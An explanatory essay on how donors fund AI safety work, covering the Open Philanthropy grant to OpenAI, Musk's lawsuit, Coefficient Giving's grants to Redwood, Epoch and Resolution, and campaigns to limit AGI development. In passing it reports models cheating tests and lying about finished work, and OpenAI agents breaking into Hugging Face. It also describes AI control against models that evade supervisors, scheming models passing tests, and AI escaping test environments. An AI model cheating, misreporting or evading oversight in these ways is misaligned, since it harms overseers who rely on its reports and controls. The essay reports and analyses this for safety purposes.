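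OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

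Open Philanthropy (2017) said that general support would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It expected leading organisations to become essential to safety research, especially if universities fell behind. It thought a leading developer could offer safety researchers good careers, make their concerns more respectable, and influence policy if transformative AI seemed close.

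Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, based largely on the views of its technical advisers. Vicarious, an AI company co-founded by Dileep George, was a possible third, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to be confident.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the grant, which was much larger than its others in AI safety. It was willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship with OpenAI to help it react to whatever happened. Since OpenAI had other sources of money, the grant wouldn't make it too dependent on one funder.

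Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time advanced the state of the art in AI. But it did not discuss whether its grant to OpenAI might bring AGI closer, which became the main criticism of the grant.

Open Philanthropy did disclose close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also spoke to other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding. The ties probably gave it better information about OpenAI than most donors could get, but they also made it harder to refuse the grant or criticise OpenAI afterwards. The disclosure allowed readers to discount Open Philanthropy's judgement, but they had no independent assessment to use instead.

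### The three review questions

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year, and more thoroughly before any renewal. It set itself three questions.

It is unclear whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did. According to Campos and Schiff, OpenAI prioritized practical safety research in its early years, and Amodei and Christiano each led its safety team at some point. But both men worked there before the grant, so Karnofsky's board seat can't explain their presence. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, has said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but also that it is hard to establish what any one director changed.

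The public record contains no decision that clearly went differently because of Karnofsky. That is a weak return for a grant justified by influence, though he could have talked his colleagues out of a bad idea without the public learning of it. Much of the evidence would come from confidential board discussions, so outsiders may never know how much influence he had.

OpenAI was plainly still one of the few leading AI research groups when Musk's lawsuit against it came to trial. By then, he was accusing its founders of turning his donations into an $800 billion business, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI when it was less than two years old, and this part of its reasoning has held up very well. But the more accurate that forecast was, the more harm the grant could have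 done if it sped OpenAI up.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with it. The two had once disagreed about how widely to distribute powerful AI, because Open Philanthropy thought it might become important to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since moved closer to that view. Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement that remained, though it expected some to arise.

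After 2020 Amodei left to start Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Christiano left to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Open Philanthropy lost two of its closest contacts at OpenAI, though their departures don't prove that the remaining leaders cared less about safety. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, so he had no vote when the directors removed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. Altman returned within days. Since a majority of the board couldn't enforce its decision, one seat would have given a donor little power in a serious dispute.

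To decide on renewal, Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. People in the field still disagree about OpenAI's effect on risk. Campos and Schiff describe one camp that thinks OpenAI and Anthropic take the risks much more seriously than other developers, such as Meta. Another camp blames the two companies for much of the acceleration in AI and doubts that their safety research makes up for it.

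### Whether the grant sped up AGI

Critics say that the grant helped OpenAI succeed, and that OpenAI's success sped up the whole field. When Open Philanthropy's money arrived, OpenAI had more use for it than the $1 billion pledged by its donors suggests. Some of the grant's admirers had called the seat a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of that pledge, but this compares the grant with money promised rather than money received. Musk, one of the best-known donors, gave $38 million in all, so the grant was almost four-fifths as large as his total. His direct donations stopped in 2017, the year of the grant, according to OpenAI's lawyers.

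Moskovitz replied that OpenAI would have survived without the grant by raising money a little earlier or from someone else. He thought it would most likely have created its for-profit company before 2019, though its original donors might also have given more. He even hopes that Open Philanthropy's involvement slowed OpenAI down.

Musk stopped donating, which makes it less likely that the original donors would have filled the gap. Investors are a more plausible substitute. Microsoft invested in OpenAI as early as 2019 (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

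If OpenAI was spending $30 million a year, the grant would have covered one year's costs, and without it OpenAI would have needed investors up to a year sooner. If Microsoft had been just as willing to invest then, OpenAI would have had a large computing budget earlier, so the grant may have delayed AGI slightly. If investors had first wanted to see better results, OpenAI might have had to abandon some expensive experiments, so the grant may have sped AGI up. Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, but the grant could still have sped it up or slowed it down, and the effect was probably small.

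Open Philanthropy's endorsement may have been worth more to OpenAI than its money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if OpenAI hardly needed the $30 million, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a leading AI safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that people deciding how to help with AI safety would see OpenAI on the list of grants and take that as a recommendation.

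Readers of Hoffman's blog disagreed. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and suggested it might have charged for the seat so it could politely refuse other organisations that asked for one. Another said that little of the pledged $1 billion might be available yet, in which case $30 million could matter a lot.

Hoffman answered that this would only make the grant look worse. Either the money substantially helped OpenAI grow, which he thought increased the risk, or it made little difference and OpenAI gained an endorsement. He considered both outcomes harmful. A supporter of OpenAI could accept the same two possibilities and see no harm in either, so the dispute depends on whether OpenAI's work was dangerous.

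The grant's endorsement of OpenAI could have affected where people chose to work. Some defenders of the grant think that safety-minded staff mattered far more to OpenAI than the money did. These staff could have made OpenAI more careful, but skilled researchers would also have sped up its work. Nobody has shown how many of them joined because of the grant.

### Early investors in DeepMind and Anthropic

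Other donors have sought influence by buying shares. Campos and Schiff call DeepMind the first AI company with the stated mission of developing AGI. It found its first investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute, several years after the institute had begun to focus on AGI's dangers. Jaan Tallinn was another early investor.

Investors usually keep their votes and their access to the founders only while they hold shares. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its former shareholders had no formal say in how it developed AGI. Ideas from the Singularity Institute lasted longer. Campos and Schiff note that AI safety researchers still use concepts it emphasised, such as alignment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). Spreading those ideas cost far less than keeping a stake in DeepMind would have.

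In 2021, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. They had more evidence about Anthropic's founders than Thiel had about DeepMind's, since Amodei had already led safety work at OpenAI. If Anthropic kept up with its competitors, its staff could do safety research on the most capable models and perhaps persuade other companies to copy their precautions. But Anthropic would have to build those models itself, and would give its competitors another reason to hurry.

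Early investors also tend to lose influence as a company grows. Someone who owns 10% of a company will own 5% if the company doubles its shares and sells the new ones to others. A donor therefore has the most influence when the founders need money badly and their technology is still weak. By the time the company can build something dangerous, later investors may have supplied nearly all its capital. The donor's remaining shares may also be worth a fortune, which would worsen the conflict of interest that some funders now have rules to limit.

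### What a donor can enforce

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have settled whether a donor without influence can hold a developer to its founding purpose. According to *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026), the case concerned his $38 million donation. Some accounts wrongly credit him with the whole $1 billion pledge.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in August 2024. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for the charity's stated purpose. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken that trust and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a profit-making business. Musk asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust. His expert witness attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations,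 about 3,500 times what he had given.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI and stopped funding it when they refused. Musk said he had left because his co-founders wanted to start a for-profit company without giving him a fair share.

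On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never reached the question of the trust. He had three years to bring the claim for breach of trust, and the jury found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021. Musk maintained that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limit on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit company in 2019.

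Once the jurors found that the claims were filed too late, the verdict form's instructions meant they did not have to go further. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

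Musk announced that he would appeal. A party normally has to wait until the whole case is over to do so, and his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still open, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the dismissed claims. When Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, appeared some time after 10 August, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge had also appointed a mediator for the entire dispute, so the parties could still settle before any appeal. Reports of an appeal already under way that summer concern a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

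An appeal would be difficult. The date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. The jury was also advisory, which complicates an appeal because its verdict technically has no standing with a higher court, according to law professor Shari Diamond, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Even if Musk won an appeal on the time limit, a court would still have to decide whether his gifts had created a trust and whether OpenAI had broken it.

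Donors therefore still don't know whether an AI developer's founding mission can bind it after they pay. In the United States, state attorneys general usually have a clearer right than donors to enforce a charity's purposes. Donors who want firmer protection can write the purpose into the grant agreement, pay in instalments and require repayment if the recipient becomes a business. They also have to object promptly, since Musk lost because he waited too long.

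Such terms could protect the donor's gift, but they would give the donor little control over the rest of the developer's work. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 was more than 300 times as large as Open Philanthropy's grant. A developer that needs that much money can usually afford to turn down a donor whose conditions interfere with its plans.

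## The case for funding safety research

A donor who can't steer an AI developer can pay other people to study the risks. Supporters of this approach think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that companies have too little reason to do the research that might prevent one. They add that few others pay for such research, and that early funding trains the researchers and builds the organisations the field will need later.

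In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen describe protection from an AI catastrophe as a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a company could fund a $10 million study that would prevent $100 million of harm on average, but only $5 million of that harm would fall on the company. It would lose $5 million by funding the study, although society would gain $90 million. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that stops to work on safety may fall behind. Berger and Oehlsen report that many current and former employees of leading AI companies would prefer to move more cautiously but feel that others would speed ahead anyway. Governments could correct this, but they have been slow to respond.

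Companies do publish safety research. Customers want AI that follows instructions, so some of this work pays for itself, and it may also speed up AGI. Companies have much less incentive to do research that would delay a product or expose its faults, so outside funding probably adds the most there.

The claim that few others fund safety research is less true than it was. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. If climate giving has stayed the same, it would be about five to eight times the roughly $1.85 billion planned for AI safety in 2026.

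A small field may also lack good projects rather than money. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety grants. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. By contrast, according to Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, reviewers for the British government's Alignment Project read more than 800 applications from 42 countries and thought about 100 were very promising, which left them £13 million to £17 million short. An open call can reach people whom a few busy grantmakers have never heard of. But Irving was appealing for money, so he had a reason to overrate the applicants.

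The argument for early funding draws on examples such as Epoch AI, which started in 2022 and is now a standard source of data on AI progress. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act when better AI models made technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work.

### Visibility, safeguards and capacity

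Coefficient sorts its AI safety grants by three aims. The first is visibility, which means finding out what AI systems can do and how they might fail. Berger and Oehlsen point out that developers can't fully predict a model's abilities before they train it, so a dangerous ability might be discovered only after millions of people have access. Coefficient pays for tests, forecasts, public data and journalism. One grant helped Percy Liang of Stanford University create Cybench, a test of hacking ability that government institutes now use to examine models before release.

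Safeguards make a catastrophe less likely once someone has noticed the danger. They include filters that block harmful answers, security that stops thieves from copying a model, and research on laws and industry standards. Coefficient supported Theorem, a start-up developing ways to prove that AI-written code does what it should.

The third aim, capacity, covers field-building such as fellowships, courses and career advice. If a test shows that a model could help design a virus, someone has to build a filter to prevent this, and they may need a year of training first.

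Coefficient also funds faster scientific and economic progress, for much the same reason that it funds safety. New ideas benefit many people who never pay for them, so markets produce too few. Berger and Oehlsen cite an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research and development returns about $14 to society. In AI, Coefficient looks for uses that companies would neglect. For example, it has supported the Nobel Prize winner David Baker, who uses AI to design vaccines against diseases such as syphilis.

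Safety can help progress too. Berger and Oehlsen argue that the public backlash after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station held back American nuclear energy for decades. But they also think nuclear regulation has become too strict, so the same industry shows how safety rules can go wrong.

Coefficient has to compromise when the two goals conflict. Its grants to improve the way science works could speed up biology, including discoveries that make it easier to engineer a pandemic. It therefore devotes about 20% of those grants to work that should also improve biosecurity, and believes this makes the grants as a whole good for biosecurity. It chose the 20% figure by judgement rather than calculation. In AI, Berger and Oehlsen expect the median outcome to be good, but they spend most of the money on preventing the worst outcomes.

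### From a call for proposals to $70 million grants

Open Philanthropy divided the 21 research areas in its 2025 call for proposals into five groups. In the first, one team tries to make an AI follow its rules while another looks for ways to make it break them. Three others covered studying how models deceive people, looking inside models, and developing theories to predict what models will do. The last covered ideas that fitted nowhere else. Open Philanthropy hoped that researchers who had produced bad behaviour in a laboratory would recognise it when it arose by accident. Applicants could ask for anything from access to commercial models to money to start an organisation.

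In 2026 Coefficient Giving began to put much more money into individual organisations. It says that it made most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks that year. It encourages organisations it trusts to ask for more money, especially for computing and for salaries that can attract people from companies.

Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. It helped develop AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to get around its supervisors. Researchers might let a suspect model write software while another model inspects its work, then ask a team to try to sneak a flaw past the inspection. Researchers don't need to know the suspect model's goals to use this approach. The British AI Security Institute has since taken up the research. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents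 hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Few people outside AI companies have the skills for such an investigation.

Coefficient is funding Epoch AI to gather information about AI. Its $68 million renewal is more than twice what it gave Epoch over the previous four years, and will help Epoch roughly triple its capacity. Epoch plans to run more tests of AI models, collect more data and do new work on the economics of AI. Coefficient argues that companies have little commercial reason to collect such data for the public, although investors in AI can use it too.

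The grants to Redwood and Epoch expand organisations with track records, whereas Jacob Tsimerman's institute had none when Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for it. Leading mathematicians may be more willing to work on AI safety if a peer like Tsimerman invites them. But a Fields Medal, though excellent evidence of mathematical ability, is weak evidence that the winner can run an institute, and Coefficient had only 12 days to assess whether Tsimerman could.

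In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that control methods could fail against an AI capable enough to collude without being detected or to distinguish a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant in the hope that theoretical research can help with such systems.

### The bet on Resolution

Irving left the AI Security Institute and helped found Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research. Coefficient confirmed its $160 million grant six weeks after their first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

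Companies mostly test their safety methods on the best models they have. Irving worries that a method could pass those tests and then fail on a superintelligence, whose work people could no longer check. He told 80,000 Hours about a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After his team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers can describe one mathematically and study whether a safety method would work on it. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges between them. Resolution would like to prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a method of this kind makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare with enough training. It doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but developers could change their training to match the assumptions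 more closely.

Theoretical work on alignment has so far had little effect on how companies train their largest models. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, a post launching the organisation Resolution, Irving and colleagues give two reasons to think that AI can now speed theory up. Since late 2025, coding agents have been good enough to run experiments, and more recently AI models have made progress in research mathematics, including settling a question posed by Paul Erdős. Because people can check a proof step by step, they can let an AI make many attempts and discard the failures. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to pursue several theories at once, hoping that a partial success in one will fill a gap in another.

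The bet could fail if the theory is too simple. A proof can be valid and still reveal little about real AI if one of its assumptions is badly wrong. Irving and colleagues accept this and also want to test their theories with experiments.

AI systems may also produce research that is wrong in ways people can't see, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues. Two of its four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution. According to the paper, checking a proof is fairly easy, but it is much harder to judge whether an experiment on a weak model is relevant to a superintelligence, and experts may all make the same mistake. If developers train an AI on human approval of such judgements, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.

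Models already make false claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These tasks encourage cheating, so the rates in ordinary research are probably lower. But much alignment research has no easy check like running code to see whether it works.

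Even sound studies can mislead people who combine them carelessly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same unproven theory of how AI behaves. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly scheming against its developers. It takes ten tests, each of which a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets a scheming model pass every one, the same results leave about a 9% chance that it is scheming.

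Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could expose these problems early. Researchers could give AI agents a problem that was solved after their training data ended and see how often they reach the right conclusion. They could also ask an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. If the team kept missing the errors, Resolution's AI-assisted research would deserve much less trust.

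Irving would count the discovery of a serious obstacle as a success. He gives an example from his time at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, which didn't persuade the judge. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and that other methods of using AI to supervise AI could have the same weakness.

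The bet is less likely to fail because finding either a good method or a serious obstacle would count as progress. It would still fail if Resolution found neither, or if developers ignored an obstacle it found. Irving thinks AI development should slow down now, and he and his colleagues stayed outside the companies partly because "we might need to yell".

Companies might also be too late in learning how to evaluate alignment research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), finds it somewhat reassuring that difficulty in evaluating work also slows the automation of capability research, which gives companies a reason to solve the problem. But he thinks some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, and the solution may come after much of the time for using it has passed.

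The grant probably makes less difference than its size suggests, because several of Resolution's founders already did alignment research at the AI Security Institute or at Timaeus, another non-profit. For them, the grant mainly adds computing, engineers and closer collaboration. Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that their hiring may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could start other organisations.

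### Public and academic programmes

Public programmes usually choose among projects that researchers propose, whereas Coefficient often chooses an organisation and lets it decide what to study. At the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's alignment team reviewed the applications, so researchers in the field made the choices. The project began with just over £15 million and has grown since. Its backers include Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but Manifund found no figures for what each gave.

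AI Forge, run by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, is narrower. It works with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and invites proposals for research on understanding, controlling and testing AI. Applicants send an abstract first, which saves them from writing a full proposal with little chance of success. Resolution couldn't apply because it isn't a university, and it would need more than 100 of the programme's $1.5 million awards to match its grant from Coefficient. The awards also last only one year, which suits a project with a clear end better than a new research group.

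In 2026, ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a call for research proposals on the dangers of many AI systems interacting. The funders offered up to $10 million in total. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or up to $1 million if they justified it, over one or two years. Such a call suits an academic who already has a salary and needs a research assistant and some computing.

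Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academics, through calls for proposals on subjects its staff choose. It selected 27 projects in February 2025 and no longer accepts unsolicited proposals. Michael Belinsky, who led its AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Manifund could find no named successor, and his departure may have contributed to Schmidt Sciences' delay in announcing its 2026 awards.

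### Funds paid for by AI companies

AI companies also pay for research by outsiders, but they have a stake in its findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Google, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

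The fund announced its most recent grants in December 2025 and appears to be winding down. It says the remaining money will support narrow projects on urgent problems. These projects can help a company whose staff already know what they need, but they are less likely to lead anyone to question whether the company should be building such systems at all.

Mercor's fund accepts applications at any time from institutions in America and Britain. The research it supports includes work on AI systems that escape from test environments or detect that they are being tested. Grants can pay for the time of experts on Mercor's own platform, so some of the $5 million may return to Mercor as revenue. Nvidia's gift of computing also introduces researchers to its products, but the computing is just as useful to them.

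The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience work, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Safety researchers have no way to apply to the foundation, so they can't use a public call for proposals to learn what it wants, and outsiders can't compare the projects it funds with those it turns down.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by letting someone else choose which research to fund. In the Alignment Project, they contribute to a common pool and a government team reviews the applications. A researcher whose results embarrass one of the companies has less reason to worry about losing the next grant, although the companies could still stop contributing.

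### What funders can measure

Safety funders want to prevent something that has never happened, so they measure success by what they can count. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, including at AI companies. BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 people. Governments use tests that Coefficient paid for, and newspapers cite Epoch's data.

These figures are stronger evidence that people want what the grants produce than that the grants reduce risk. If 80 of every 100 MATS fellows enter the field, and 60 of them would have done so anyway, the programme has added 20 people, some of whom may do work that makes little difference. Government use of a test is better evidence, because an official has decided the results are worth having, but a company can still release a model that does badly on it.

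Some research targets are so vague that no one can tell whether they have been met. FAR AI obtained more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025 from backers including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Frontier Model Forum's fund. It plans to double its team of 15 researchers, which anyone can check. But *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also promises three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, without defining a breakthrough.

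Even a real success is hard to trace to one grant. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient's work on AI governance, credits most concrete progress to dozens of people working for years, largely out of sight. His examples include government AI safety institutes, companies' own safety policies and limits on chip exports. Several funders could reasonably claim some credit for the same result.

Supporters can reply that a grant may be worthwhile even if nobody can measure its effect. Coefficient's bar for health grants would justify spending about $32 million to reduce the chance that everyone dies by one in a million, so the grant to Resolution would need to reduce it by five in a million to meet that bar. Such a small reduction may seem easy to achieve, but nobody could distinguish it from zero by counting papers or fellows.

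Funders can at least decide in advance what would count against a grant. Resolution's extra $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, which are signs of growth. Coefficient could also ask how often Resolution's reviewers catch errors deliberately planted in AI-written research. If they missed too many, Coefficient would have a reason to hold back the money, although a good score wouldn't prove that a superintelligence was safe.

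## The case for funding limits on AGI development

A safety method can prevent a catastrophe only if it is ready before the AI that needs it. Some donors doubt that alignment research will produce such methods in time. They would rather fund work on rules that slow or stop AGI development, ways to check that developers follow them, and campaigns to win support for them.

In *where i am donating in 2024* (2024), a private donor explains changing course for this reason. The donor sees a "disturbingly high probability" that alignment will still be unsolved when superintelligent AI arrives, and is most optimistic about advocacy for government rules to pause or slow development.

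### Where supporters of research disagree

The argument depends on five claims:

1. AGI could cause a catastrophe, and it may arrive within years.
2. Alignment research probably won't be ready by then.
3. Companies won't wait for it, because their competitors would overtake them.
4. Governments could slow every developer that matters, and could tell whether they complied.
5. Donations can make governments noticeably more likely to do so.

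Most supporters of safety research, including Coefficient Giving, accept that AGI is dangerous and that competition discourages caution, but they are more hopeful about the research than advocates of funding limits are. Some researchers, such as Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, also want a slowdown, which would give their work more time.

The sharper disagreement is about what governments would do and whether donors could influence them. Suppose alignment research has a 30% chance of being ready in time, and a five-year delay would raise that to 60%. A campaign with a 5% chance of winning the delay would then add 1.5 percentage points on average. Spending the same money on research would do as well if it raised the chance from 30% to 31.5%. If the delay would raise the chance only to 40%, because researchers wasted the time or some developers carried on in secret, the campaign would be worth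 a third as much. Nobody knows the real numbers, so donors who are equally afraid of AGI can reasonably disagree about whether to fund the campaign or the research.

### Jaan Tallinn's priorities

Jaan Tallinn, who has also invested in AI companies, reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024. Not all of that money went towards limits on AI, but such limits are prominent in his published priorities. In December 2026 he went further and called for a moratorium on developing the most capable models, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026).

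In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira, an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, divides the priorities into restrictive and constructive efforts, as Tallinn does.

Two of the restrictions apply to the computing that AI needs. Developers train the most capable models in large data centres, which are hard to hide. If these data centres needed a certificate, a regulator would know who could train a dangerous model and could threaten to withdraw the certificate. A speed limit would cap the size or pace of training runs, so that each new model was only somewhat more capable than the last and researchers had time to study it. The cap would have to fall over time, since better methods let developers train more capable models with the same computing.

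Liability laws would give companies a stronger financial reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a company had no reason to fund a safety study because most of the harm the study would prevent fell on other people. If courts made the company pay for all the harm it caused, it would save money by funding the study. Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay damages larger than its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

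Veto committees would let outsiders block the large-scale release of a model. They would need legal powers and independence from the company, and even then they might act too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A committee that ruled only on releases could not have prevented that break-in. Tallinn also supports labels that tell people when they are dealing with a machine. These could make some manipulation harder but would do little to contain a dangerous model.

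An off-switch is a means of halting AI development or shutting down AI systems everywhere. Building one would be mostly legal and institutional work. Governments would need to know where the relevant chips were, agree on who could order a halt, and be able to enforce it. People who see no need for a halt today could still support building the switch, much as they might support installing a fire alarm. The switch would have to exist before an emergency, and it might still fail against an AI that had already copied itself to unmonitored computers.

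Tallinn's constructive efforts are meant to help if powerful AI comes anyway. They include chips that report on their use or shut down automatically, measurable safety guidelines that people can understand, and "protective moralities" that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people well. Shapira describes protective moralities as a last-ditch effort that is better than nothing.

### Freedom and fairness

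Many of these limits would give a great deal of power to someone, such as an official who can withdraw a certificate or order a shutdown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has separate evaluators for projects concerned with the abuse of power. It created its Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024 because it thought seeking bipartisan agreement could neglect values that one political side tends to champion.

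The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference by those in power. It defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts, such as birthplace, don't avoidably determine a person's chances in life. The fund rejects the idea that one track is for the right and the other for the left.

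According to Shapira, the Freedom track covers free speech, privacy, private property, the independence of self-governing territories, and ways to avoid concentrated authority. The Fairness track covers monopolies in AI development, abuses of power, and wider access to AI and to decisions about it, particularly for the world's poorer majority. In 2026 the Freedom track recommended almost four times as much money as the Fairness track, though not necessarily for work on these subjects.

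Both tracks could fund limits on AI companies. But an evaluator who cares most about freedom might support a law against AI surveillance and oppose a global off-switch, because a government could use the switch against its critics.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute began mainly as a funder of research and now runs its own campaigns for limits on AGI development. Elon Musk's 2015 gift paid for most of its first round of grants, about $7 million for 37 research projects. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu tokens worth about $665 million at market prices. Selling that many tokens drives down their price, so the gift was worth less in cash, but it still made the institute one of the richest organisations in the field. Manifund's table of funders leaves out the institute, so it probably understates the money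 available for campaigns.

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer paused, but the letter got newspapers and parliaments discussing the idea, which is roughly what a campaigner would expect from a first attempt.

The Future of Life Institute recently awarded more than $100,000 in a creative contest, according to its *Wrapping up 2025*. Over 300 people or teams submitted work based on *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in which the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, argues against building AGI. The 24 winners received an average of a little over $4,000 each. The institute's other projects include a "Protect What's Human" campaign, a declaration on "pro-human" AI, and an index that grades AI companies on safety.

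### A prize for inspecting AI laboratories

A limit is of little use if nobody can check whether companies obey it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering between $5 million and $20 million to non-governmental organisations that get leading AI developers to help inspect one another. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as the model being stolen or escaping from its test environment.

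As 杨 (2026) explains in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, each inspection needs three participants. An independent organisation experienced in auditing AI starts and takes responsibility for the inspection. It hires a rival developer as a contractor to supply experts, computing and AI tools. The inspected company agrees to take part to improve its security and earn trust. Tallinn is putting up at least $5 million, and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If others gave $10 million, the prize would reach its maximum of $20 million.

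Inspectors of AI companies need help. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another organisation had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often left out details or made mistakes. A rival company could have lent them experienced engineers.

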